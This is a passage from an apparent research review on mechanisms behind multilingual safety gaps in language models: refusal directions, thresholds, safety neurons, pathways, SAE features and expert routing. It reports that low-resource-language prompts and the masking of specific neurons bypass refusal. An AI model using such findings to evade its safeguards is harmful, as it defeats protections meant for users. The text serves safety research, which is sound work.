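An example with invented numbers shows how a weaker signal could produce the behaviour seen in Swahili. Suppose a model gives each request a harmfulness score, which is how far its activation lies along the harmfulness direction, and refuses whenever the score exceeds a refusal threshold of 5. This simplifies how refusal depends on the score, and nobody has found a component of a network that works exactly like this.

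Suppose harmful requests in English have an average score of 8 and harmless ones 2, while in another language the averages are 4.5 and 0.5. Also suppose the scores in each of these four groups follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.

In the other language, the difference between a random harmful score and a random harmless one averages 4 and has a standard deviation of √2, so

AUC = Φ(4/√2) = Φ(2.83) ≈ 0.998,

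where Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve that lies below z standard deviations above its mean. By this measure the model separates the two kinds of request almost perfectly. But the threshold is half a standard deviation above the harmful average, so the share of harmful requests that the model refuses is

1 − Φ(0.5) ≈ 0.31.

The table also shows what would happen with a threshold of 2.5.

| Language | Threshold | AUC | Harmful refusal | Harmless refusal |
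|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 5 | above 0.999 | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| Other language | 5 | 0.998 | 31% | 0.0% |
| Other language | 2.5 | 0.998 | 98% | 2% |
| English | 2.5 | above 0.999 | 100.0% | 31% |

A threshold of 2.5 works well in the other language, but in English it makes the model refuse nearly a third of harmless requests. The model would need a different threshold for each language, or higher scores in the weaker language. Adding 2.5 to every score in that language has the same effect as lowering its threshold to 2.5, so steering can test this account.

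### Do scores fall, and does raising them restore refusal?

Aziz and colleagues computed a direction from ten high-resource languages. In all three of their models, harmful requests in low-resource languages had lower average scores along this direction than those in high-resource languages, as this account requires.

They took these scores at the last token of the prompt, where Zhao's team found that activations mostly reflect the coming decision. If the score reflected only whether the model was about to refuse, the refusal rates would determine the AUC:

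AUC = 0.5 + (harmful refusal − harmless refusal) / 2.

Llama refuses 9.8% of harmful requests in Amharic and 7.0% of harmless ones. If the last token carried only the final decision to refuse or answer, it would separate harmful from harmless requests with an AUC of 0.51, barely above chance. The measured AUCs were far above chance in every language, so the last token must carry more than that decision. It could also carry information about harm or topic, or a leaning toward refusal too weak to make the model refuse.

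To test whether low scores cause the failures, Aziz and colleagues added their direction to the activations at 13 strengths, from zero to three times its length. Refusal rose in the low-resource languages and peaked at a larger addition than in the high-resource languages. A shared threshold and lower starting scores would produce this pattern.

Kompella and Mahajan took harmful Indian-language prompts that Sarvam-30B had answered and added the harm direction at every step of generation. The model then refused 65% of them (95% confidence interval 50% to 78%) but only 4% of harmless prompts. To check whether any disturbance would make the model refuse, they also added a random direction of the same length, which produced refusals only about 13% of the time.

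The difference between 65% and 4% is some of the best evidence for the threshold account. If harmful requests sit just below the threshold and harmless ones far below it, the same push should move many harmful requests over it but few harmless ones. The exact rates are uncertain, though, because the same setting gave 80% in a separate comparison of layers.

Some of the evidence fits this explanation less well. Refusals of harmless requests rose in the extended PolyRefuse tests. If every score in a language had fallen, these refusals should have almost disappeared, as they do in the invented example.

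Errors by the automatic judge may explain part of the rise. Aziz and colleagues had people check 600 answers in low-resource languages, and the judge had labelled as refusals 32 of the 473 answers (6.8%) that people found were not refusals. But such errors can't plausibly account for Qwen refusing 39.8% of harmless requests in Yoruba. Either harmless Yoruba requests score unusually high, or Qwen refuses them for reasons unrelated to harm, such as not understanding them.

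Low scores also can't be the only problem if raising them doesn't restore refusal. In the invented example, adding 6, the full distance between the English averages, would make the model refuse every harmful request. When Ivanova added the English vector, though, Qwen2.5-14B still answered over 40% of harmful requests in Bashkir and Tajik. A larger addition might have produced more refusals, but the later layers might also respond less to the same signal in these languages. In experiments by Aziz and colleagues, Qwen still answered about half of all harmful Amharic requests, even after a classifier flagged them and the team added the direction.

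The threshold is also too simple a description of Sarvam-30B. Kompella and Mahajan found that the requests the model refuses and the ones it answers overlap considerably along the harm direction, with averages at most 0.95 standard deviations apart. If a cut-off on the harm score alone decided which requests the model refuses, the two groups would not overlap. In the invented example, the averages for harmful requests on either side of the threshold would be about 2.5 standard deviations apart.

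The effect of the harm direction also depends on how long it is applied. When Kompella and Mahajan added it for a single pass through the network, its effect on the probability of a refusal word faded within about two layers and was gone by the output. The intervention worked only when they repeated it for each new token. Sarvam writes out its reasoning before it answers, and its refusals seem to build up over that text rather than depend on a single comparison between a score and a threshold. This may not be true of the smaller models in the other experiments, which answer directly.

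### Sorting the failures into types

Ifebi and colleagues tried to classify failures by where they occur. They computed a refusal direction r from English prompts that the model refused and English prompts that it answered, and they treated the model as refusing a request with activation h when

r·h > τ,

with the threshold τ set at 0.95. They then assigned each layer, in each language, to one of three types of failure:

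- In an upstream failure, the harm signal is too weak to feed refusal.
- In a downstream failure, the model represents the harm but something suppresses the refusal signal.
- In a mixed failure, both signals are weak.

The team classified most layers in all three models as mixed, a few in the languages with the least text as upstream, and none as downstream. The team concluded that nothing suppresses the refusal mechanism once it receives an adequate harm signal.

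The classification depends heavily on the threshold, and the paper gives no reason for choosing 0.95. It also uses the same value in every layer and model, even though the scale of the activations differs. Along the main direction of the team's refusal cone, for example, 0.95 is about a tenth of the margin between harmful and harmless English prompts in Qwen, but a third in Llama. It would be better to use the score at which a model refuses half of its English requests, and to check that this threshold predicts refusals of new English requests before applying it to Yoruba.

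The line between mixed and downstream failures is also unclear. The paper first defines a mixed failure as one in which both signals are weak, but its results describe mixed failures as cases where the harm representation is present but the refusal signal is too weak. That is close to what most readers would call a downstream failure. Qwen's failures in Swahili could fit either description. The absence of downstream failures may therefore result more from the definitions than from how the models behave.

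Ifebi and colleagues also compared, in each language, the size of the harm signal at the end of the request with the size of the refusal signal at the end of the prompt. If a weak harm signal gives refusal too little input, languages with stronger harm signals should have stronger refusal signals.

| Model | Correlation between harm and refusal signals |
|---|---|
| Aya Expanse 8B | −0.79 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.68 |
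| Qwen2.5-7B | +0.53 |

Only Qwen shows the expected relationship, in which languages with stronger harm signals also tend to have stronger refusal signals. In Aya and Llama, refusal signals tended to be weaker in those languages. This fits the finding that harm and refusal are separate, but it counts against the idea that failures come simply from a weak harm signal. The measurement could be misleading, because a large signal doesn't help a model separate harmful requests from harmless ones if the scores in that language also vary more. The team acknowledges that its evidence is correlational and leaves direct tests, such as activation patching, to future work.

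One behavioural result does suggest a threshold. Ifebi's team tested ordinary translations and three kinds of altered text, and a model mostly refused or mostly complied in almost every combination of language and alteration. A threshold would produce such sharp changes, since with the invented numbers, lowering the harmful average from 6 to 4 cuts refusal from 84% to 16%. But intermediate rates are common in other data. In the extended PolyRefuse tests, Llama refused between 38% and 45% of harmful requests in four of the six low-resource languages.

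### Is the representation of harm intact?

The first version of the abstract by Aziz and colleagues, from May 2026, made the strong claim that the "relevant representation is present" but that the calibration of the safety decision failed to transfer between languages. In other words, the scores were good enough, but the threshold was in the wrong place.

Balani and Panda (2026), in *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide*, dispute this, arguing that PolyRefuse's harmful and harmless prompts are too easy to separate because they are worded differently. To test this, they trained probes on English activations and applied them to nine other languages, using two sets of prompts. The easy set, like PolyRefuse, drew on AdvBench and Alpaca. The hard set came from XSTest, a benchmark in which harmless prompts are worded like harmful ones. The table shows some of the AUC values for Qwen2.5-7B.

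| Language | Easy set | Hard set |
|---|---|---|
| English | 1.000 | 0.997 |
| French | 1.000 | 0.993 |
| Hindi | 1.000 | 0.931 |
| Telugu | 0.998 | 0.791 |
| Swahili | 0.991 | 0.786 |
| Amharic | 0.977 | 0.561 |

On the easy set, AUC is high, as Aziz's team found. On the hard set, it falls sharply in the low-resource languages and is close to chance in Amharic. Aya Expanse gave similar results.

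A better threshold can't make up for a loss this large. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.786 means that the harmful and harmless averages are about 1.1 standard deviations apart, compared with 4 in the invented example. Even with the best threshold, the model would then refuse only about 71% of the harmful Swahili requests, along with 29% of the harmless ones that resemble them.

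The size of the drop is less certain than it looks in the table. Balani and Panda measured each set at the layer where the English probe worked best, layer 13 for the easy set and layer 23 of 28 for the hard one. Languages share less of their representations in the late layers, so some of the drop may come from the change of layer. Running the hard set at layer 15, where Aziz's team measured Qwen, would show how much of it does. Balani and Panda also describe the prompts they label harmful as safe requests that only resemble unsafe ones. Those prompts are unsafe in XSTest, so the mistake is probably in the description, not the data.

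To check for translation errors, Balani and Panda translated the prompts back into English and compared them with the originals. The Telugu, Arabic and Vietnamese prompts matched the originals about equally well, yet AUC fell by 0.21 in Telugu and by no more than 0.04 in the other two, so poor translation is unlikely to be the whole cause. Splitting words into many tokens might account for about half of the link between the drop and the amount of text in a language, but nine languages are too few to separate the effect of token splitting from that of the amount of text.

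Aziz and colleagues are more cautious in their current abstract, where they say that a complete lack of information about harmfulness can't explain many of the failures. They add in the paper that some cases may need better representations. Balani and Panda's results fit this narrower claim, since an AUC of 0.79 is still well above chance. But Aziz and colleagues still call the problems "action failures, not representation failures" in their title, which is a stronger claim than the evidence supports.

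### Representation failure or action failure

This dispute is partly about words. In the invented example, the distance between the harmful and harmless averages shrinks from 6 in English to 4 in the other language, and the midpoint between them falls from 5 to 2.5. The threshold stays at 5.

| Change from English | Harmful average | Harmless average | Harmful refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller distance only | 7 | 3 | 98% |
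| Lower midpoint only | 5.5 | −0.5 | 69% |
| Both | 4.5 | 0.5 | 31% |

The smaller distance between harmful and harmless requests is a weakness in the representation because it makes them harder to tell apart. The lower midpoint loses no information, so "action failure" seems the better name for its effect. But the same activations and behaviour could also be described as a failure to represent how harmful a request is, since the model scores it lower in Swahili than in English.

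Developers need to know whether the model's harm signal is intact or degraded before they can choose a fix, as *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) points out about a similar problem with encoded prompts. If the signal is intact, they need to change how the model uses it, but if it has degraded, the model needs more or better safety data. The researchers tried to determine which was the case with a probe, then withdrew the attempt and reported only behaviour, mainly because their evidence from inside the model was correlational.

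The explanation probably varies between models and languages. Llama in Swahili looks much like the invented example. It refuses 38.6% of harmful requests and 0.8% of harmless ones, so higher scores or a lower threshold might fix much of the problem. In Amharic, by contrast, Qwen seems to have both a weak harm signal and a weak response to it. It refuses harmful and harmless requests about equally rarely, its activations hardly distinguish harmful requests from similar harmless ones, and adding the harmfulness direction often fails to make it refuse.

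## Neurons, pathways and features that carry refusal across languages

The refusal direction sums up what many parts of a model write into the residual stream. Ablating it doesn't show which parts those are, or whether the parts that produce refusals in English also work on requests in Swahili. In *Who Bridges Safety?*, Miao, Qiu and colleagues (2026) looked for these parts and concluded that the language gap is a routing failure, in which the parts that produce refusals serve every language but harmful requests in some languages don't reliably reach them.

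### Scoring neurons

A feed-forward network expands a token's vector into a longer list of numbers, then combines them into an update that the model adds to the residual stream. Each number in that list is the activation of one neuron. Models of the size used in these experiments have several hundred thousand neurons.

The most direct way to find out whether a neuron matters for refusal is to switch it off and see what changes, but this takes a separate run for every neuron. Miao and colleagues used a cheaper estimate. Roughly,

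score = activation × gradient,

where the gradient is how quickly the log-probability of a refusal rises as the neuron's activation rises. If a neuron has an activation of 2 and a gradient of 0.3, its score is 0.6, so switching it off should lower the log-probability by about 0.6. This is only an approximation, because it assumes that the effect stays proportional all the way down to zero.

The team calculated these scores in English and nine other languages while the model processed 802 harmful prompts, each followed by a refusal. For each language, they kept the top 3% of neurons in each layer. They then dropped any that also ranked in the top 3% on 1,000 ordinary prompts with ordinary answers, since those neurons probably handle grammar or vocabulary. The remaining neurons are the safety neurons for that language.

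Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) had earlier made the same comparison for attention in *Who Transfers Safety?*. They define a neuron as a single row or column of an attention weight matrix, and score it by how much the model's output changes when they switch it off. More than 90% of the top-scoring neurons for harmful prompts were also top-scoring for ordinary ones. Excluding these left fewer than 0.3% of all neurons as safety neurons.

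Zhang's team reports that languages with fewer safety neurons are less safe, and considers this scarcity a main cause of the gap. But the overlap figures suggest the opposite. In Llama-3.1-8B, the two top groups overlapped by 94.8% in English and 91.0% in Bengali. If the groups are the same size, as the method implies, safety neurons make up 5.2% of the top group in English and 9.0% in Bengali, where the model is much less safe.

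### From neurons to pathways

A list of neurons doesn't show how a signal travels between layers, so Miao and colleagues used two methods to look for links between safety neurons in neighbouring layers.

One is co-activation, which the team measured by recording whether each neuron was active on each prompt and calculating the correlation for each pair. Suppose two neurons are each active on 50 of 100 harmful prompts. If they were unrelated, both would be active on about 25 of the prompts. If both are active on 40, the correlation is (0.40 − 0.25)/0.25 = 0.6. The team kept pairs whose correlation was statistically significant and clearly stronger on harmful prompts than on ordinary ones.

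The other is propagation. The team replaced a neuron's activation on harmful prompts with its average on ordinary prompts, then measured how much each safety neuron in the next layer changed. They kept a link if the change was at least two standard deviations above the typical change when random neurons were replaced the same way, and at least 5% of the receiving neuron's usual activation.

A language's safety pathway combines both kinds of link. Co-activation accounts for 3,923 of the 3,971 pathway units in Gemma-2-9B and 4,773 of the 5,038 in Qwen3-8B. Most of the links rest on correlation alone, although the word "pathway" suggests a traced flow of signals.

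To test the pathways, the team masked them by replacing the activation of every neuron in a pathway with its average on ordinary prompts. They then masked only the shared pathways, the part that each language has in common with English. The table shows the share of harmful requests that received an answer GPT-4o judged harmful, averaged over languages other than English. AdvBench-x is a translated version of AdvBench.

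| Model and benchmark | Unmodified | Random pathways masked | All pathways masked | Shared pathways masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, AdvBench-x | 32.5% | 32.7% | 82.7% | 91.7% |
| Qwen3-8B, MultiJail | 43.9% | 45.1% | 77.4% | 79.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, AdvBench-x | 31.4% | 34.3% | 60.3% | 52.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MultiJail | 43.9% | 41.2% | 61.2% | 53.7% |

Masking random pathways of the same size changed little, so the effect doesn't come from disturbing the model in general. Comparisons are safest within a row, because Qwen's unmodified rate on AdvBench-x varies across the paper's experiments, which cover different sets of languages. The rate is 22.8% in another experiment and 14.4% in a third.

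Masking removes neurons rather than the links between them, so these results alone can't show that the links matter. To test this, the team also masked neurons from outside the pathways, matched layer by layer to the pathway neurons in importance and activation. On AdvBench-x, masking the pathway neurons in Qwen raised the rate of harmful answers by 61.1 percentage points, compared with 9.3 for the matched neurons. Masking neurons that fire together on harmful prompts therefore has a far larger effect than masking neurons with similar importance scores that don't fire together.

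One explanation is that the signal travels along these links. Another is that neurons that fire together tend to write the same thing into the residual stream, so their effects add up, while the effects of unconnected neurons partly cancel. In that case, the pathway would be a list of the main neurons that write the refusal direction. Measuring how much each pathway neuron contributes along that direction would test the second explanation.

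The exact set of links also seems to matter little. With a stricter co-activation test, the new pathway's overlap with the original was only 0.41, where 1 means identical, but the rate of harmful answers after masking fell only from 79.4% to 77.2%. Miao and colleagues take this as a sign that the critical part survived, but it also means that the method can't locate the pathway precisely.

### Why masking fewer neurons can have a larger effect

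Masking only the shared pathways does more damage in Qwen than masking the full pathways, which is odd because the shared pathways are a subset of the full ones. In Llama, however, masking the subset had a smaller effect on both benchmarks. Earlier, Zhang and colleagues had masked all of a language's safety neurons and then only the shared ones. Xie, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Kernel*, later did the same with another set of feed-forward neurons, counting a neuron as shared only if it was in the top 5,000 in all six languages they studied. The table shows how many percentage points each kind of masking added to the rate of harmful answers on MultiJail.

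| Study | Qwen3-8B, all | Qwen3-8B, shared | Llama-3.1-8B, all | Llama-3.1-8B, shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | +32.6 | +11.9 | +36.0 | +5.7 |
| Miao and colleagues | +33.5 | +35.2 | +17.2 | +9.8 |
| Xie and colleagues | +60.4 | +52.7 | +49.9 | +45.1 |

The shared components account for between a sixth of the full effect and slightly more than all of it. Zhang and colleagues describe masking the shared neurons as about as damaging as masking all of them, but in their own data the damage is about a third as large in Qwen and a sixth as large in Llama. Their averages include English for the full set but not for the shared set, though this is unlikely to explain so large a difference. Refusal may depend on shared components more in the feed-forward networks than in attention, although the three teams also scored neurons differently.

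One possible reason the subset has a larger effect in Qwen is that masking more neurons damages the model's ability to write a useful answer. The judge counts an answer as harmful only if it does what the user asked, so more incoherent answers would lower the rate of harmful answers even if the model refused no more often. Counting the incoherent answers in each condition would show whether this happens.

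The full pathway may also contain neurons that work against refusal, so masking all of it would remove some of these along with the neurons that promote refusal. Kompella and Mahajan found evidence of such opposition in Sarvam-30B, the Indian-language model. They estimated each component's effect on the first word of a refusal by multiplying activation and gradient in a similar way. In the last layer, the feed-forward part scored +9.5 and attention scored −8.9, so the two nearly cancelled. They also found opposing effects of equal size in Qwen3-30B-A3B, though a simpler method attributed almost no effect to attention in that model.

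Errors by the judge may also contribute. When Miao's team compared GPT-4o with a second automatic judge, the two agreed on 97% of answers in English but only 65% in Swahili. Such errors are a weaker explanation for the nine-point difference on AdvBench-x, because the same judge rated both conditions, but they could easily account for the difference of under two points on MultiJail.

### How much of the result is circular

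Miao and colleagues identified neurons that help the model write refusals and showed that the model refuses less without them. Some drop was almost guaranteed, because the neurons were chosen for their role in refusals. But the experiment also shows that these neurons are few, that many of them contribute in both English and other languages, and that random neurons don't have the same effect.

The circularity is a bigger problem for the routing explanation. The team measured activations over the tokens of the refusals, so the pathways describe what happens while the model is refusing. When a model answers a harmful Swahili request, it isn't writing a refusal, so the neurons for writing refusals will be less active. Saying that the request failed to reach the refusal pathway may therefore only restate that the model didn't refuse.

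The same problem affects the finding that languages with more pathways are safer. The method searches for neurons that contribute to refusals in each language, so it will probably find more of them in languages where the model refuses readily, whatever the reason.

Xie and colleagues avoided much of this by using only prompts to choose neurons. For each neuron, they subtracted its average activation on safe prompts from its average activation on unsafe prompts. They also divided this difference by the neuron's usual variation, then put both values on a common scale and added them to get the neuron's score. They used no refusals and didn't treat English as the reference language.

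About a fifth of the top 5,000 neurons for each language in Qwen3-8B were shared across English, Chinese, Italian, Korean, Thai and Bengali. By chance, six such lists would have almost no neurons in common. Masking the shared neurons raised the rate of harmful answers from 16.4% to 69.1%, while masking random neurons raised it only to 17.6%. So shared neurons that matter for refusal can be found without looking for them in refusals.

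This still doesn't prove that the neurons detect harm, because the prompts were translations of one another, and neurons that respond to the typical topics or wording of unsafe prompts would also appear on every list. Some languages also seem to share more safety neurons than others. *Targeted Interpretable Safety Neuron Enhancement for Multilingual Vision-Language Large Models* (2026), which examined models that also take images, found only moderate overlap between languages. Safety neurons from German worked better in French and Spanish than those from Chinese did.

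### Sparse autoencoder features

A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, which makes it hard to say what the neuron represents. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that tries to break activations into more meaningful pieces. It learns a large dictionary of directions d₁, d₂, and so on, and rebuilds each activation as

h ≈ b + a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + …, with no aᵢ below zero,

where b is a constant vector. Its design allows only a few of the amounts aᵢ to be above zero at once. Each direction is a feature, and aᵢ is how active that feature is. As Qian and Scherrer explain, researchers check what a feature represents by looking at the inputs that activate it most.

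Upadhyaya and Sikdar used these features to study how safety relates to language in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. They covered English, Chinese, German, Arabic, Vietnamese, Indonesian, Russian and Hindi. Their autoencoders for Llama have 32,768 features per layer, of which about 64 are active at a time.

The prompts came from TechHazardQA, a set of 7,745 ethically doubtful questions about technology, which the team translated with Google Translate. Three language models voted on whether each answer was harmful. In every layer and language, the team then chose three sets of five features, using activations at the last token of the prompt:

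- Harm features were most informative about the answer and more active before harmful ones.
- Harmless features were most informative about the answer and more active before safe ones, which include refusals.
- Language features best identified the language of the prompt.

The "harm" features therefore track what the model is about to do, not necessarily whether it has detected that a request is harmful. Only Llama's English harm features and its German and Vietnamese harmless features peaked before the late layers. The features also influence the reply. Removing the five Hindi harm features from one late layer of Llama cut harmful answers from 27% to 8%.

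### Where languages share safety features

To compare two sets of features, Upadhyaya and Sikdar matched each feature in one set with the most similar direction in the other and averaged the cosine similarities. The best match among five random directions in Llama's activation space would have a cosine similarity of about 0.02.

The middle-layer peak in sharing appeared only in Llama and Gemma. The German and Chinese harmless features in Gemma, for example, had an average similarity of 0.62 across the middle layers. In Qwen, sharing was highest in the late layers, where similarity reached 0.68 for Arabic and Russian harm features and 0.75 for Indonesian and Vietnamese harmless features.

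In all three models, English safety features overlapped least with those of the other languages. In the late layers, English's similarity with any other language was at most 0.09 in Llama, 0.25 in Qwen and 0.10 in Gemma. If English safety features are this separate, it is hard to explain why refusal vectors computed from English prompts work well in other languages.

English may look isolated because of how the autoencoders were trained. The team trained the ones for Llama and Qwen largely on the Pile, a mostly English collection of text, along with chat logs. *Multilingual Steering by Design* (2026) argues that autoencoders trained only on English favour features common in English and represent connections between languages poorly. An autoencoder trained mostly on English could learn many specialised features for harmful content in English and a few broad ones that all the other languages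 share. English would then look isolated even if the model processes it in much the same way as the others. Repeating the comparison with autoencoders trained on text balanced across languages would show whether this is the cause.

Using only five features per set adds to the uncertainty. If two languages use the same 50 features but rank them differently, their top fives might not overlap. A refusal vector combines the effects of all the features, so two languages could have nearly parallel refusal vectors even if their top five features differ.

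### Safety features and language identity

Upadhyaya and Sikdar also measured how closely each language's safety features align with the features that identify that language. For harm features in the late layers, the average similarity was 0.30 in Llama and 0.34 in Qwen, with a high of 0.57 for Hindi in Qwen. In Gemma it was about 0.08 to 0.13. In Llama and Qwen, the features that predict a harmful answer therefore partly overlap with those that identify the language, and editing one set tends to disturb the other.

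This could contribute to uneven refusal. If the signals that determine whether a model answers or refuses overlap with those for Hindi, simply writing in Hindi could shift the decision. Gemma, where the overlap is small, is also the most reliable of the three models across languages, which suggests a connection. But three models are too few to establish one, and the team says it can't explain why the models differ.

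The paper's discussion and results conflict on which features are more language-specific. The discussion says that harmless features are more tied to language identity than harm features in Llama and Qwen, so refusal should be harder to transfer between languages than harm detection. The results mostly show the opposite. Harm features became more aligned with language identity toward the output in both models, while the alignment of harmless features in Llama fell below its average. Languages also shared harmless features more than harm features in the late layers of both models. In Llama, the highest similarity between two languages in these layers was 0.275 for harmless features and 0.166 for harm features.

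The measurements, which deserve more weight than the discussion, suggest that in Llama and Qwen the features that precede safe answers are at least as widely shared across languages as those that precede harmful ones. In Gemma's late layers, the features that precede harmful answers are more widely shared. These findings don't extend to low-resource languages such as Yoruba or Khmer, since none of the eight languages studied is low-resource.

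### Expert routing in Sarvam-30B

Mixture-of-experts models literally route tokens. They replace the single feed-forward network in a layer with many alternatives, called experts, and a small component called a router sends each token to a few of them. In Sarvam-30B, 18 of the 19 layers work this way, and each router sends a token to six of 128 experts.

Kompella and Mahajan recorded which experts the model used for each prompt. For every language and layer, they listed the ten experts whose use correlated most strongly with whether the prompt was harmful. Each Indian language shared five to seven of these ten experts with English at layer 11, but only zero to two at layer 18, the last. The average overlap, measured as the number of experts on both lists divided by the number on either, was 0.43 at layer 11 and 0.03 at layer 18, where random lists would give 0.04. Overlap varied across layers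 in the same way in Qwen3-30B-A3B, which complied with 28% of harmful requests in the Indian languages and 7% in English.

The team calls this a possible mechanism for the language gap. A harmful Hindi request would pass through much the same experts as an English one in the middle of the network. Just before the output, it would go to different experts, which might be worse at producing a refusal.

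But *Multilingual Routing in Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) found that even on ordinary text, models use similar experts across languages in the middle layers and language-specific ones in the early and late layers. Some divergence in the late layers would therefore occur even if refusal worked equally well in every language. Kompella and Mahajan argue that the collapse is specific to harm, because the experts linked to particular categories of harm still overlapped at 0.12 in the last layer. That is about three times the chance level, but still low.

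An overlap at chance level could also have a simpler explanation. If no expert in the last layer has much to do with harmfulness, the ten highest correlations are mostly noise, and the lists will look random even when the languages use the same experts. Splitting the English prompts in half and comparing the two English lists would test this. If they don't match each other either, the mismatch with Hindi isn't evidence that the two languages use different experts.

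In other models, the choice of experts doesn't seem to determine whether the model refuses. *RARE* (2026) compared a refusal and a compliant answer to the same harmful request. The choice of experts differed much less between these two than between refusals of different requests, so it seems to depend mainly on what the request is about. In *Decomposing Refusal Steering in Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026), some experts seemed to specialise in harmful prompts when the analysis counted only the top expert for each token. This specialisation largely disappeared when the analysis counted all the chosen experts. The study also found that much of the control over refusal lies outside the experts.

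Routing could matter more in languages with little training data. *Understanding Multilingualism in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (2026) found that high-resource languages rely on shared experts, while low-resource languages depend more on experts that other languages don't use. If safety training mostly changed the shared experts, requests in low-resource languages might bypass some of its effects. None of the studies described here tested this with harmful requests.

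### Does "routing failure" add anything to "weak signal"?

If a Swahili request produces a weak harm signal, the neurons that respond to that signal will be less active, and the request will appear not to reach them. Calling this a routing failure only redescribes the weak signal in terms of components. A routing failure would be a separate explanation only if the connection between detecting harm and refusing worked worse in Swahili even when the harm signal was strong enough.

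Ahnouch and Elaachak (2026), in *Semantic Fibers and Cross-Gram Interference*, give a mathematical way to separate such cases. They treat refusal as a readout, a direction u that turns an activation h into a score u·h, which the model compares with a threshold. Suppose u = (1, 0.5), the threshold is 3 and a harmful English request has the activation (4, 0), for a score of 4. Its translation could fail in different ways:

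- If its activation is (4, −4), its score is 2 and the model answers. The harm signal, the first number, is intact, and a readout of (1, 0) would give both versions a score of 4. This is a fault in the readout.
- If its activation is (2, 0), and harmless requests in that language can also land there, no readout can separate them. This is a fault in the representation.

In a third, intermediate case, a readout that ignores the language exists, but it needs such large weights that it also amplifies noise. Most of the paper's tests use artificial data. Ahnouch and Elaachak tested one real multilingual model and found this intermediate case, and the exact correction made results worse on new prompts.

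Only the readout fault can usefully be called a routing failure. It plausibly describes languages in which a probe separates harmful from harmless requests well but the model seldom refuses. It doesn't fit Amharic in Qwen well, because harmful requests there are hard to distinguish from similar harmless ones.

In Sarvam, strengthening the harm signal restored most of the missing refusals in Hindi and Tamil. This suggests that the connection between the harm signal and refusal still works in those languages, since strengthening the signal should otherwise have had little effect. A broken connection is a more plausible explanation for Bashkir and Tajik, because Qwen2.5-14B still answered many harmful requests in those languages after Ivanova added the English refusal vector.

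None of the neuron studies compares requests in different languages that have equally strong harm signals. Researchers could take harmful Swahili requests whose harmfulness scores match those of English requests that the model refuses, and measure how strongly the shared safety neurons respond before the reply begins. A weaker response in Swahili would point to a routing failure. If the response is the same, the difference in signal strength is enough to explain why those neurons are less active on typical Swahili requests.

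## How training produces the unevenness

A weak harm signal, or a weak link between that signal and refusal, could arise in pretraining or safety training. Pretraining determines how closely the activations from a Yoruba request resemble those from its English version. Safety training then teaches the model to refuse when certain activations appear. These are mostly activations that English requests produce, because most of the examples are in English. In their review, Lemofouet and colleagues blame both uneven pretraining and a shortage of preference data in the affected languages.

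### How far an English update reaches

Suppose a model's refusal score is u·h, where h is the activation and u is a vector that safety training adjusts. Training in English raises the scores of harmful requests and lowers those of harmless ones. Each step does this by adding to u a small multiple of r(en), the average harmful activation in English minus the average harmless one. In another language x, the difference between harmful and harmless scores then grows by

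η × r(en)·r(x),

where η is the step size. In an invented example, harmfulness shows up in three features. All languages share one of them, only English uses the second, and only Yoruba uses the third. The step size is 0.1.

| Language | r | Growth per step | After five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | (3, 1, 0) | 1.0 | 5.0 |
| German | (3, 0, 0) | 0.9 | 4.5 |
| Yoruba | (1, 0, 3) | 0.3 | 1.5 |

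The Yoruba vector is as long as the English one, so a probe trained on Yoruba could separate harmful from harmless requests equally well and have a high AUC. But most of the vector's length lies along a feature that English training never affects, so the model would still seldom refuse harmful requests in Yoruba.

More English training wouldn't necessarily help. Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, writes the gradient at the last layer, for the first word of a refusal, as

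g = W(p − e).

Here W holds the stored token vectors, p lists the probabilities the model gives to each token, and e puts all the probability on the correct token. Once the model starts its English refusals correctly, p is close to e and the updates become tiny, which could leave Yoruba stuck at 1.5.

The share of the English effect that reaches language x is the same quantity as Oppong and colleagues' retained component. By this argument, it should predict how well English safety training carries over to x if researchers measure it before the training, but Oppong's team measured it in models that had already undergone safety training.

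Real training also changes the layers that produce h. For a small step, Labunets estimates the change in the training example's activation as −ηJJᵀg, where J is a matrix of how strongly each weight affects that activation. If the training example is in English, the same algebra gives the change in a Yoruba prompt's activation as −ηJ(yo)J(en)ᵀg(en). An English update therefore changes Yoruba activations only to the extent that the same weights affect the activations of both prompts in similar ways.

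Labunets worked in English with a small model, OLMo-2 1B, to test the account of where refusal directions come from. Training on the first words of refusals changed the model's activations in ways that partly matched its refusal direction. When many refusals start with the same word, their gradients all contain that word's vector, which may be why refusal is so concentrated in one direction.

Refusal tied to an English opening word may still work when the user writes in another language, as it seems to in at least one model. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani, 2026) tested OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B in 12 European languages. The model almost always refused with the same English sentence, and it gave harmful answers to no more than 2% of harmful requests.

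### Toxicity and the neurons that languages share

The clearest example of English training spreading to other languages involves toxic text, not refusal. In *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages*, Li, Yong and Bach (2024) trained models with direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses pairs of answers to make the preferred one more likely relative to the other. They trained on 24,576 pairs of toxic and non-toxic continuations, all in English. They then prompted the models in 17 languages and sampled 25 continuations of each prompt. The table shows how often at least one of the 25 was toxic.

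| Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| mGPT 1.3B | 46.8% | 3.9% |
| BLOOM 7.1B | 49.2% | 14.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | 64.2% | 20.1% |
| Aya-23 8B | 56.8% | 23.2% |

The larger models improved less, probably because the team adjusted fewer than 2% of their parameters.

To find out why the training spread, Li and colleagues looked at individual neurons in mGPT. A neuron has a key vector, which determines what activates it, and a value vector, which it adds to the residual stream when active. They trained a toxicity probe on English comments and picked the 100 neurons whose value vectors were most similar to it. Of these, 36 were active while the model continued toxic English prompts.

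Although the team found these neurons using only English, some of their value vectors promoted related words in several languages, and toxic prompts in many languages activated them. Lowering the activations of these 36 neurons, out of 196,608, cut average toxicity across the 17 languages from 0.175 to 0.032. DPO training in English also lowered their activations in every language.

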